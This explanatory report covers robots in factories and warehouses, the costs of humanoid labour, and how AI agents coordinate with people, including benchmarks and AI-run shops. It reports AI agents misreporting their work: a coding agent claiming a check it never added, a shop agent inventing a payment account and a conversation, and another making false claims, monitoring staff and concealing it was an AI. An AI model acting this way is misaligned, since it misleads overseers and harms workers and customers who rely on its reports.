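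The incident with the patrol cars was probably also difficult because the car had to infer what the police wanted. The gap was open and looked wide enough to drive through, but the police had positioned their cars to keep everyone back. A human driver knows why officers would hold up traffic, and can infer what they want even from an arrangement of cars they haven't seen before. Hand signals pose a similar problem. A raised palm may mean "stop until I wave you on", so a car that stops briefly and then moves off has followed only part of the signal. A human driver who is unsure can also open the window and ask.

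Drivers at least share a fairly small set of signals, many of them defined by law. In a restaurant kitchen, a cook carrying a pan of hot oil may just say "behind", and the others know not to step back. A robot that missed the word would have to be light and slow enough for the cooks to bump into safely, or stay so far from them that it got little done.

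## Where do robots do paid work, and is it worth the cost?

Most robots that do paid work today operate where people seldom go, so few have to interpret what people around them say. The largest group is industrial robots, typically jointed arms that weld, paint or lift things in factories. About 5 million were in use in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026. Many industrial robots only repeat stored movements and need little or no AI.

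Warehouse robots are mostly low, wheeled machines that carry shelves, bins and parcels. Amazon deployed its millionth robot in June 2025 and uses robots at more than 300 sites. Most of them are probably not among the 5 million industrial robots counted by the International Federation of Robotics, because its definition excludes machines without an arm. The federation counts professional service robots separately. Makers shipped almost 250,000 of those in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

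Humanoids, which have roughly the size and shape of a person, are a much smaller group. Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installed worldwide in 2025, more than 80% of them in China, according to the trade site IIoT World. Factories installed nearly 40 industrial robots for every humanoid installed anywhere. Only a small share of the humanoids seem to do productive work.

### What redesigning a warehouse achieves

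Amazon's most common robots move shelves rather than individual products. A drive unit called Hercules slides under a tall set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker at a fixed station. Amazon says the robot navigates by reading a grid of markers on the floor, in an area that only specialists may enter. Workers no longer walk the aisles looking for each item, but they still have to find it on the shelf, grasp it and scan it. In Autor's terms, Amazon made the robot's part of the job easy by simplifying its surroundings.

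Amazon says robots play a role in 75% of orders, but BTW Media, a trade publication, points out that this can be true while people still handle nearly every item. At a newer warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, eight robotic systems store goods, bring them to workers at a comfortable height, and sort and move the finished parcels. Amazon estimates that sites like this will be 25% more productive. If that means output per hour of labor, the same number of parcels would need 20% fewer hours. Amazon hasn't published the baseline or separated the robots' contribution from that of better software and packaging. The site is still due to employ 2,500 people.

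Picking single items off a crowded shelf is much harder to automate. In a trial from January to March 2025, the warehouse's software assigned 6,561 requests to an Amazon picking robot. The robot attempted 5,157 picks and completed 4,690. That is 91% of its attempts but only 71% of the requests, because the robot skipped many items it found no good way to grasp. People had to handle the requests it didn't complete.

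Robots have done somewhat better at putting items onto the shelves. *Stow* (2025) describes an Amazon robot built only for this job, which stowed 224 items an hour in March 2025, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. The paper estimates that people would stow 4.5% faster overall if robots filled only the top rows, because nobody would need a stepladder. Amazon has divided the work in much this way. According to Fortune (2025), its picking and stowing system, Vulcan, handled the top and bottom shelves in November 2025 while people did the two in between, though it was active in only a couple of warehouses.

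Even Amazon, which designs both the robots and the buildings, sometimes has to abandon a machine. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced a system of several coordinated arms in October 2025. Amazon had stopped using the system by the following February, although it says other projects still use the underlying technology.

### Humanoids shipped and humanoids at work

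By June 2026, the Shanghai company AgiBot had built 15,000 humanoids. Late that month, eight of them worked around the clock for six days on a tablet production line in Nanchang, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*. They loaded tablets into testing machines, unloaded them and sorted out the faulty ones. IIoT World reports a rate of 310 tablets an hour and a success rate above 99.9%, or at most about one failure every three hours. AgiBot planned to have 100 robots there by the end of September, which would still be less than 1% of the 15,000 it had built. Its head of supply chain says that the main bottleneck is no longer manufacturing but finding enough commercially viable uses.

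Many of the other humanoids are probably used for research, demonstrations or data collection. The Chinese company Unitree sells some for under $10,000, but McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* describes their payload as negligible, which rules out most industrial work. In *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, a McKinsey consultant estimates that about 200 humanoids are working in factories worldwide. The estimate seems to predate several deployments in 2026, but even 2,000 would be a small share of the humanoids built.

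One of the best-documented robot jobs is at a factory in South Carolina that belongs to Schaeffler, a German maker of car parts. A humanoid called Digit, made by Agility Robotics, picks up 25-pound baskets of metal parts at a stamping press and carries them to the next stage, which takes about a minute. It works two four-hour shifts a day, recharging in between. Digit can't yet detect people nearby, so it works behind a plexiglass barrier. Schaeffler expects a version that can work without the barrier by the end of 2026, and plans to use hundreds of Digits by 2030. Neither company has said how many Schaeffler uses now.

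Toyota's Canadian subsidiary put seven of Agility's Digit robots to work moving car parts in April 2026, after comparing several makes of robot. Across all customers, Digits have worked more than 65,000 hours, about as much as 32 full-time employees work in a year. Agility has orders worth more than $300 million for its next model, but orders are weak evidence of how much work the robots will do.

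In January 2026, UBTech, another Chinese maker, said its newest humanoid, the Walker S2, was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. The company made 500 units in 2025. By 2027, it aims to make 10,000 a year and reach 80% of human productivity. Airbus and the chipmaker Texas Instruments have bought some, but Airbus describes its project as early concept testing.

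Carmakers report much the same. In South Carolina, BMW has tried out a humanoid made by Figure that moves parts from containers into trolleys. A BMW logistics executive said in August 2026 that such robots were "still slower than humans", as Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* reports. Mercedes is testing Apptronik's humanoids for sorting and handling components. Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, intends to use its robots to organize parts for assembly workers. Tesla has cleared factory space to build its Optimus humanoid, though making more robots won't necessarily put more of them to useful work.

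Robots are already faster than people at some very narrow jobs. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), a Xinhua report published by People's Daily Online, describes a robot that cuts threads into holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker. In another trial, the same type of robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. That is too few tasks to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, and a single eight-hour trial can't show how the robot would handle dust, wear or a new batch of parts.

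The garment robots in the same report have a harder job because they handle cloth. Aitu, a company in Zhejiang, is testing robots that separate pieces of fabric and lay them flat for sewing. It reports a 97% success rate at separating the pieces for one type of product and one fabric. At that rate, a robot separating three pieces a minute would fail about five times an hour. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says the robots do single steps well but can't run a whole production flow without people, and expects to spend until 2028 proving them one step at a time.

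Nearly all of these figures come from companies that make or sell the robots, and almost none include how often a person had to intervene. Investors may be getting more cautious. By September 2026, Boston Dynamics had shelved a stock market listing and Chinese regulators had slowed a rush of listings by humanoid makers, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026).

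### What an hour of robot work costs

Agility says its Digit robot costs $10 to $25 an hour, while an entry-level job at the Schaeffler factory pays about $20. These numbers are comparable only if the robot does as much in an hour as a person. A robot that costs $15 an hour and works at half a worker's speed would take two hours, and cost $30, to do what the worker does in one.

That is before charging and supervision. A fuller estimate is

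cost per worker-hour of output = (r + w/n) / (s × u)

where r is the robot's hourly cost, w is the hourly cost of a supervisor, n is the number of robots each supervisor looks after, s is the robot's speed as a fraction of a worker's, and u is the share of paid time it spends working. The figures in the table are illustrative. They assume that the robot costs $15 an hour, including the time it spends charging, and that a supervisor costs $30.

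| Robot's speed | Battery | Supervision | Cost per worker-hour of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | no time lost | none | $30 |
| 50% | charges one hour in four | none | $40 |
| 50% | charges one hour in four | one person per 10 robots | $48 |
| 50% | charges one hour in four | one person per 3 robots | $67 |
| 80% | charges one hour in four | one person per 10 robots | $30 |
| 80% | no time lost | one person per 10 robots | $22.50 |
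| 100% | no time lost | one person per 10 robots | $18 |

Only the last robot is cheaper than a worker paid $20 an hour. But the wage understates what a worker costs, because the employer also pays for things like insurance, breaks and recruitment. If the full cost is $30 an hour, the robot at 80% speed costs less than the worker as long as it doesn't stop to charge. Lou says that Chinese garment makers can't recruit enough people. Where a job would otherwise go unfilled, a slow robot may be better than leaving a sewing machine idle.

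Speed matters so much because every other cost is divided by it. Raising it from 50% to 80% saves $18 in the table, which is more than the robot's hourly cost. Supervision matters less if one person can look after ten robots, but if the robots need frequent help, like the ones in RoboColosseum, the number would be closer to three.

Most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey, while shifts last eight to twelve. The Walker S2 deals with this by swapping its own battery. Agility's next Digit is supposed to run for up to 22 hours on a charge, which would cover a full shift if it holds up with heavy loads. Bigger batteries extend the running time, but they make the robot heavier and increase the fire risk.

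A company that buys its robots also needs to keep them busy. McKinsey gives a typical cost of $150,000 to $500,000 for today's prototypes and thinks humanoids must cost $20,000 to $50,000 to compete with human labor in most industries. The research firm IDTechEx is more optimistic. According to IIoT World, it estimates that a humanoid pays for itself in about six months with heavy use and 15 months with average use, and puts the average price in 2024 at about $114,700. At that price, a robot would have to save about $26 an hour, day and night, to pay for itself in six months. One that does half the work of a $20-an-hour employee saves at most $10 an hour, so earning back its price would take nearly 16 months of nonstop work, or more than five years of 40-hour weeks, before any spending on repairs, power or supervision. A six-month payback would therefore require much cheaper or faster robots,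 or much higher wages.

### Why carrying and sorting came first

The first jobs for humanoids mostly involve moving standard containers or parts between fixed places. McKinsey says that where humanoids can work today depends on how complex the task is and how predictable the surroundings are. Digit's job at Schaeffler is easy on both counts. Agility's engineers map the building in advance and specify what to pick up, where to find it and where to put it down. The baskets are all alike and can be held with an imprecise grip. Robot hands are still limited, and moving the baskets takes far less dexterity than assembling the parts inside them.

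Repetition also spreads the cost of setup across workstations. AgiBot's first workstation on the tablet line took about four months to go live, but later copies took one or two weeks each. A factory with a hundred identical stations can recover the cost of those four months.

Standard carrying jobs are also easier to supervise. A missing basket is obvious, and a person can put it back in a few seconds. If a robot installs a car part slightly crooked, though, the fault may not show until the car is on the road. Carrying jobs are also often the hardest for employers to fill, so a robot that does only part of the work can still be useful.

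### Humanoids or purpose-built machines

The case for humanoids is that most workplaces were built for people. A robot with legs and arms can in principle use the same aisles, stairs, doors and shelves, so the owner doesn't have to rebuild anything. It could carry bins in the morning and load a machine in the afternoon. If makers can sell the same robot to factories, shops and homes, they can produce it in huge numbers, which should lower the price. A machine for stowing items on Amazon's shelves, by contrast, has only one use. Robots shaped like people may also learn more easily from recordings of people.

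Skeptics reply that most of this flexibility goes unused. IIoT World found that every humanoid in commercial use did one to three fixed, repetitive tasks, the kind of work purpose-built machines do best. Ben Armstrong, who runs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, says humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Car factories are already heavily automated, so the gains from automating them further may also be small.

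Ordinary industrial robots are cheap by comparison. *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026*, from The Robot Report (2026), puts the market value of a year's installations at $16.7 billion, or around $30,000 per robot. That figure probably excludes much of the cost of grippers, fences and programming, but those are mostly one-off costs, and the robot may do the same job for years.

Much of the dispute is about whether robots need legs. Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief, has said that hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are". GM is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, and Renault has introduced a headless robot. Wheels are cheaper than legs on a flat factory floor, and a robot on a stable base doesn't fall over in an emergency stop. Legs are more useful on stairs and catwalks, such as when inspecting industrial plants that are dangerous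 for people.

The evidence so far favours purpose-built machines for large, stable jobs. Amazon's stowing robot reached 92% of human speed, while UBTech said its humanoid reached 50% at most, though the two companies measured different work. Amazon can justify a special blade for pushing items aside because it stows so many items. A small workshop that makes a different product every month can't justify such specialised equipment, and may have no room for a conveyor. Humanoids could be the better choice there if setting up a new task took an hour instead of weeks. RoboColosseum's tests without demonstrations suggest such quick setup is still some way off.

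Trade policy may also affect the price. In July 2026, US regulators banned imports of new Chinese humanoid models, citing risks to supply chains, although models already registered can still be sold. American companies will therefore have less access to robots from China, which makes most of the world's humanoids, including the cheapest.

### Care, construction, cleaning and repair

There is much less evidence of paid robot work in other manual jobs. The commercial deployments above are all in factories and warehouses, and McKinsey mentions support for nurses and care for old people only as things humanoids might do one day. Care combines several of the hardest problems, since a robot that lifts patients out of bed has to be strong and can't work behind a barrier. Carrying linen or medicines along a hospital corridor is much closer to what warehouse robots already do.

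Some cleaning tasks are similarly easier to automate than others. Robot vacuum cleaners and floor scrubbers are common because a floor is flat, the tool can pass over the same spot twice, and a missed patch does little harm, though somebody has to pick up the chairs and clothes first. Cleaning a greasy grill is harder to automate because it requires pressing with the right force and judging when the grill is clean enough.

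A building under construction changes every day, so a map of the site made on Monday may be wrong by Friday. Materials are heavy, the ground is uneven, and several trades work in the same space. Builders can avoid some of these problems by making walls or bathrooms in a factory, where ordinary industrial robots can do some of the work, but people still have to fit them together on site.

Repair is perhaps the furthest from the jobs robots do now, because each fault is different and the first task is to find out what is wrong. Robots can help with that part. In a 14-week trial in a pharmaceutical cleanroom, one humanoid patrolled 47 pieces of equipment to report problems, but repairs were not part of its job. It detected 47 anomalies, compared with 21 for fixed sensors, and patrolled for 312 hours, or a little over three hours a day.

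Robots also create repair work. According to BTW Media, a 2019 MIT project at Amazon studied what happens when a product falls on the warehouse floor or a drive unit breaks down. Employees may have to close off a large area before they can enter safely, which blocks busy routes and leaves other workers waiting for shelves. Xiong Rong, a robotics researcher at Zhejiang University, expects wider use of humanoids to create jobs in maintenance and debugging.

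## Why is working with people hard for AI agents?

Even if a robot could install a restaurant freezer perfectly, somebody would still have to empty the old one and unlock the back door. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as managing dependencies between activities. Activities depend on each other when, for example, they need the same limited resource, one must finish before the other starts, or both must happen at the same time. The freezer job has all three: the fitters share a passage with the waiters, the food has to come out first, and the landlord must be there when the van arrives.

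Such problems have standard solutions. People can share a passage by taking turns or letting a manager decide who goes first, and they can keep steps in order by telling the next person when a step is done. Computer programs use similar methods to share a processor. But a programmer controls a program's goals, whereas people's motives and emotions, as Malone and Crowston point out, are often extremely complex. A cook, for example, might mind waiting for a turn.

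### Moving a delivery date

Suppose an agent at a kitchen supplier moves a freezer delivery from Thursday to Friday and emails the warehouse, the driver and the restaurant's manager. The warehouse confirms the new date and the driver replies "ok", but the manager is busy in the kitchen and doesn't see the message. On Thursday morning, the cooks still come in early and pack the food into borrowed coolers, and the landlord still drives over with the key, even though the freezer isn't coming until Friday.

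The agent had sent the right information to the right people, but the new date never became part of their common ground, which is what people working together know, and know that the others know. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) argues that all collective action depends on common ground and that sending a message isn't enough to add to it. The recipient may not notice the message, may notice it without taking in the words, or may misunderstand them. The sender therefore looks for evidence of understanding, such as a nod, a phone number repeated back, or a reply that would make no sense if the other person had misunderstood. A reply from the manager such as "Then I'll empty it on Friday morning" would have been much better evidence than the driver's "ok".

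People need more evidence that a message got through when more is at stake, and some media make that evidence easier to get. In a phone call, the agent would have found out at once whether the manager had heard. An email takes less effort, but the recipient may not read it soon. The risk that someone misses the message also grows with the number of people. If each of the three has a 90% chance of reading the email in time, the chance that all of them do is about 73%.

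### What the agent would have needed

To prevent the wasted morning, the agent needed to know that the manager doesn't read email before a shift. Nobody had written this down, so the agent would have had to ask, ideally before changing the date. Language models tend not to ask enough. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of conversation logs in which models started an exchange to check or establish understanding far less often than people did. Failing to do this early in a conversation predicted poor results later. Asking about everything doesn't work either, because busy people stop replying.

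The agent also needs to track who has received, understood and agreed to the new date. Then it has to notice that the manager hasn't replied. This is awkward for a language model because it runs only when it receives input, and a missing reply doesn't provide any. The developer can fix that with a timer that restarts the model after two hours, but the model still has to judge whether the manager is busy, annoyed or on holiday, and whether to phone without being told to.

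If the delivery is three weeks away, the agent also needs a memory. A new session normally starts with no record of earlier ones, so the agent won't know that the landlord agreed only to Thursday unless the software saves notes and supplies them later. People may also mislead the agent. A driver who wants Friday off could write that the supplier's owner has already approved a further delay. A good agent would be suspicious, but it could check the claim only if it had a way to reach the owner.

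Some of these failures come from the model and others from the setup around it. One way to tell which is to imagine a competent person in the agent's place, with only the same inbox, notes and permissions. If that person also couldn't phone the manager or offer a refund for the wasted morning, a better model wouldn't help. The model is at fault if the person would have phoned and the agent had a phone but didn't use it. Missing access, memory and authority are often easier to fix than the model's own failures, although a company may have good reasons not to let an agent issue refunds.

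### Guiding a customer through a repair

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) tested whether agents could handle a technical support case in which the customer has to do part of the work. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, but only the customer can operate the phone. Another language model plays the customer, using 30 functions that check or change a simulated phone, such as turning off airplane mode. Each side sees only part of the situation, and at the end software checks whether the phone works.

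At first, GPT-4.1 solved only 34% of the 114 telecom tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. To measure how much harder it was to work through someone else, the researchers also let agents operate the phone themselves. Having to guide the customer lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini. Agents guiding a customer almost always failed tasks that required more than seven actions, but they also did much worse on long tasks than on short ones when they operated the phone themselves.

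Current models have essentially solved this test. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* lists top scores of about 99%, and GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model, is near the top. Agents can now guide a cooperative customer through a known procedure, at least in writing.

τ²-bench gives the agent the company's rules in its instructions, but a newer test from Sierra, which also made τ²-bench, requires the agent to find them in a large collection of documents. In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 37.4% of these tasks, up from 25.5% for the best model at the test's launch two months earlier. It solved 20.6% of them in all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 2% of them all four times, so it must do some tasks reliably and fail others nearly every time. A company could perhaps hand over the tasks the model does reliably, if it can tell in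 advance which they are.

The other test, *τ-Voice*, moves customer service to phone calls. With background noise and a range of accents, voice agents kept only 30% to 45% of the ability agents showed in text. This gap may be closing quickly. Barres (2026) reported in May that voice agents had taken about eight months to mostly catch up with text models that don't reason before answering.

### Real customers are less helpful

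A near-perfect score with simulated customers shows little about real ones unless the two behave alike. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this on τ-bench, an earlier version in which the customer only talks. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then had 31 AI models play the same customers. The same agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

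The simulated customers made the job easier. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might write only "Hi, I need help with a return". Very short messages made up 29% of people's messages but 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. GPT-4o was also polite about three times as often. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers politely tried another approach.

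The size of the gap is uncertain. The people were paid to play a role, so they had less at stake than someone with a cancelled flight. The automatic scoring was also poor. People said that 71% of the conversations the software marked as failures were at least partly successful, and they were less than fully satisfied with the outcome in a third of those it marked as successes. The agent did worse with a few small models trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people, though Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models couldn't follow the role-play instructions.

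*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. So the 99% on τ²-bench probably overstates how well agents would do with real callers, but nobody can say by how much without testing them with people.

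### When two agents share the work

Agents also have trouble coordinating with each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The two features were compatible, but they usually affected the same parts of the code. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time. Software then merged the two versions and tested both features.

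Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time when they split the work of adding two features. A single agent that had to add both succeeded about twice as often. Since the total work was the same, the difference comes from splitting it.

The researchers read 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other went on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as when one agent asked which approach the other preferred and got no answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which an agent warned its partner that adding a certain section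 would cause a conflict, and the partner replied that it would add the complete section.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced clashing edits. But this didn't make success measurably more likely, because they mostly agreed on who would edit which lines rather than on what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which values their code should use. When one agent proposed a plan in its first message, 29% of attempts had conflicting edits, compared with 52% of the others.

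Part of the problem was that the agents couldn't see each other's copies, so they couldn't check a claim such as "I added it at line 50". Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may make this worse. Developers teach models to distrust claims they can't verify, which helps against users who try to deceive them, but an agent that can't see its teammate's work has to take some claims on trust. No human pairs did the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how well two programmers would have done under the same restrictions.

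Larger teams did even worse, with success on 46 of the tasks falling from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for teams of simulated robots, the average success rate fell only from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, and the strongest models' rates stayed fairly steady.

Later results on the same coding tasks are much better. *Relic* (Du, Zhang et al., 2026) had agents propose working rules after repeated problems, such as requiring a review before anyone changes code that others rely on, and used software to enforce the rules the team adopted. Pairs working this way completed 371 of 469 tasks, or 79.1%. The researchers had excluded the other 183 tasks as broken, so the original scores were probably too low. But broken tasks would have lowered single agents' scores too, so they don't explain why pairs did worse. On 47 tasks where all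 agents used the same model, pairs with rules completed 28 and a single agent completed 26. This difference is too small to show that two agents are better than one, but the rules seem to have removed most of the disadvantage of sharing the work.

The rules also helped agents that had no memory of why the team had adopted them. When new agents started on a different product, their software scored 25.4% for correct behaviour with no rules, 34.6% with the rules as written text and 41.2% with the rules enforced. Human organizations use checklists and sign-offs in much the same way to deal with staff turnover.

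### Do these results carry over to people?

Experiments that pair people and models in every combination suggest that success in working with other agents is poor evidence of success in working with people, and vice versa. Khatua and colleagues assume that both rely on the same basic abilities. This is plausible for some abilities. For example, an agent that breaks its promises to another agent will presumably also break them to a warehouse manager.

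In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, one partner described 12 baskets in a certain order, and the other had to find them among 16 similar ones. The baskets had no obvious names, so the partners had to invent them. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets. Pairs of people typically settled on short names, used fewer words each round and gained about 4 percentage points of accuracy per round. Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies lost about 5 points per round. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy fell by about 15 points per round. When a person described them to GPT-5.2, accuracy showed no clear trend.

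There were only 17 to 32 pairs of each type, and the researchers had turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning so that it would reply quickly. Another 2026 study, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* by Jones and colleagues, got a different result for pairs of models, which named abstract shapes with near-perfect accuracy and outperformed pairs of people. But pairs of a person and a model still did poorly, even when the researchers told the model to be brief, as people are. Evidently, two models can develop a shared way of describing things that doesn't help either of them talk to a person.

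The same caution applies to recent successes in games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tested agents with unfamiliar partners in cooperative games, including a cooking game and the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The agents often matched or beat programs built for this purpose, though less consistently in Hanabi. Only the most capable models did this well. But their partners were other programs with the same goal of winning the game. A driver, a landlord and a restaurant manager each want something different, and none of them has to reply by a set time.

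The inference can also be too pessimistic. Two confused agents may go on misunderstanding each other, but a person often notices the confusion and puts in extra effort to clear it up. A mixed team can then succeed even if the agent coordinates badly, because the person does much of the coordinating.

### People and agents on the same team

The largest experiment on teams of people and AI agents, Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), had encouraging results. It randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Partners shared a workspace where they could chat, write text and choose or generate images. The agent could do everything a person could except submit the finished ad.

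People working with an agent each made 50% more ads than people working in pairs. A pair still made about a third more ads in total than one person with an agent, but with twice the labour. Ads made with an agent had better text, while ads made by two people had better images. Ju and Aral then ran the ads on the social network X, where people saw them about five million times, and the two groups of ads performed about equally well overall.

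People delegated 17% more work to the agent than to a human partner, and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text when working with it. They also sent more messages, and a larger share of these were instructions and plans, while human pairs used more of their messages to build rapport and express concern. Friendly talk was correlated with higher productivity in human pairs, but with fewer and worse ads when one partner was an agent. The chat may not have caused the difference, but it makes sense that an agent doesn't need encouragement.

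This experiment shows that an agent can be a useful partner when the person is at the keyboard, wants the same result and can see the same screen. These conditions avoid most of the difficulties in the delivery example. The partners didn't have to wait days for replies, persuade anyone outside the team or remember promises from weeks before, all of which an agent managing shop staff would have to do.

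### Coordination that can disappear

Businesses can sometimes remove the need to coordinate, so they don't always need agents that are good at it. The single agent in CooperBench did better than two partly because it had nobody to inform. If one system ran the supplier's stock, routes and bookings, changing the delivery date once would update all three, and the warehouse and driver would see the new schedule.

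Where several agents are still useful, a planner can separate their work in advance. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination entirely as a scheduling problem. The planner assigns the agents parts of the program that don't overlap and, if one agent's work depends on another's, decides which to merge first. This should prevent many of the clashes that CooperBench's agents tried to resolve by talking to each other, but it requires knowing beforehand which parts of the program each job will affect.

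Businesses can also make coordination with people easier to automate. A booking page with fixed delivery slots replaces an open-ended conversation with a few choices that software can handle, much as markers on the floor help Amazon's robots navigate. Agents can already do much of the routine work that remains, such as proposing times, sending reminders and answering questions about orders. Some customers will still want to deal with a person.

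Simplifying things this way works best within one company, which can tell its warehouse to use the new system. The supplier can't make the restaurant's manager read a notification, or make the landlord give up a Friday morning. If the landlord wants the tenant to repaint the back door first, the landlord will reject every slot on the booking page, and somebody has to find out why and offer something in return.

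## What happened when AI agents ran shops and a café?

Running a shop combines computer work, physical work and dealing with people. Since 2025, Andon Labs, which also set up the drone tests, has let AI agents run several real businesses while people do the physical work. The experiments therefore test only whether an agent can manage a business.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

The first shop was a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had some starting money and instructions to make a profit. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could also email Andon's staff, who restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and acted as the wholesaler without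 telling Claudius.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When a customer asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sources. But customers talked it into discounts and free items, and the shop lost money. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small, very heavy block of metal, and others wanted one too. Claudius bought a lot of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

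Claudius didn't reliably learn from its mistakes either. An employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% employee discount. Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also invented a conversation with an Andon employee who didn't exist, and the next day said it would deliver products in person while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what set this off.

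A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reports much better results with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had a database of customers and orders and could always see what it had paid for each item. It could also browse suppliers' websites, set itself reminders and collect payment before ordering. A person still had to make the purchases. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

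One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery times got longer, but they were now realistic. Enforced rules had a similar effect on the pairs of coding agents.

Giving Claudius a boss helped less. A second agent, Seymour Cash, set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash was a poor check on Claudius's weaknesses because it ran on the same model and shared many of them.

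People could still fool both agents. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters got the agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

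It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions, and employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. Andon nevertheless wrote, in a post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, that vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models, so it would try something harder.

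### Andon Market

Andon signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, an upscale part of San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and a phone line, and told it to open a store and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop opened in April 2026, selling books, candles, games and prints.

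It is difficult to link Luna's mistakes to particular models because Luna has run on several, and reports differ on which one it used in the summer. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.8. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December, a screen in the shop displayed Claude Fable 5.2.

To find staff, Luna advertised on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when asked, on the grounds that mentioning this in the advertisement would put off good applicants. Luna turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity because they had no retail experience, which seems reasonable for a shop.

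Luna made worse decisions too. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put the other 999 on sale. When it needed a painter for the storefront, it picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because it couldn't use the location menu on the review site Yelp. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

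Luna also made false claims about what it had done in the store, and monitored its employees, according to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry is an AI-generated summary and doesn't show how often either happened, but The Next Web confirms that Luna had access to the shop's security cameras.

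Customers sometimes struggled to buy anything. To pay, they had to pick up a phone and tell Luna what they wanted. When a reporter from NBC News (2026) tried to buy a candle, Luna asked which one, but the candle had no label. In June, two doctors who work on digital psychiatry came to buy mugs while Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop wasn't authorized to take their money. The doctors spent about two weeks emailing Luna about failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

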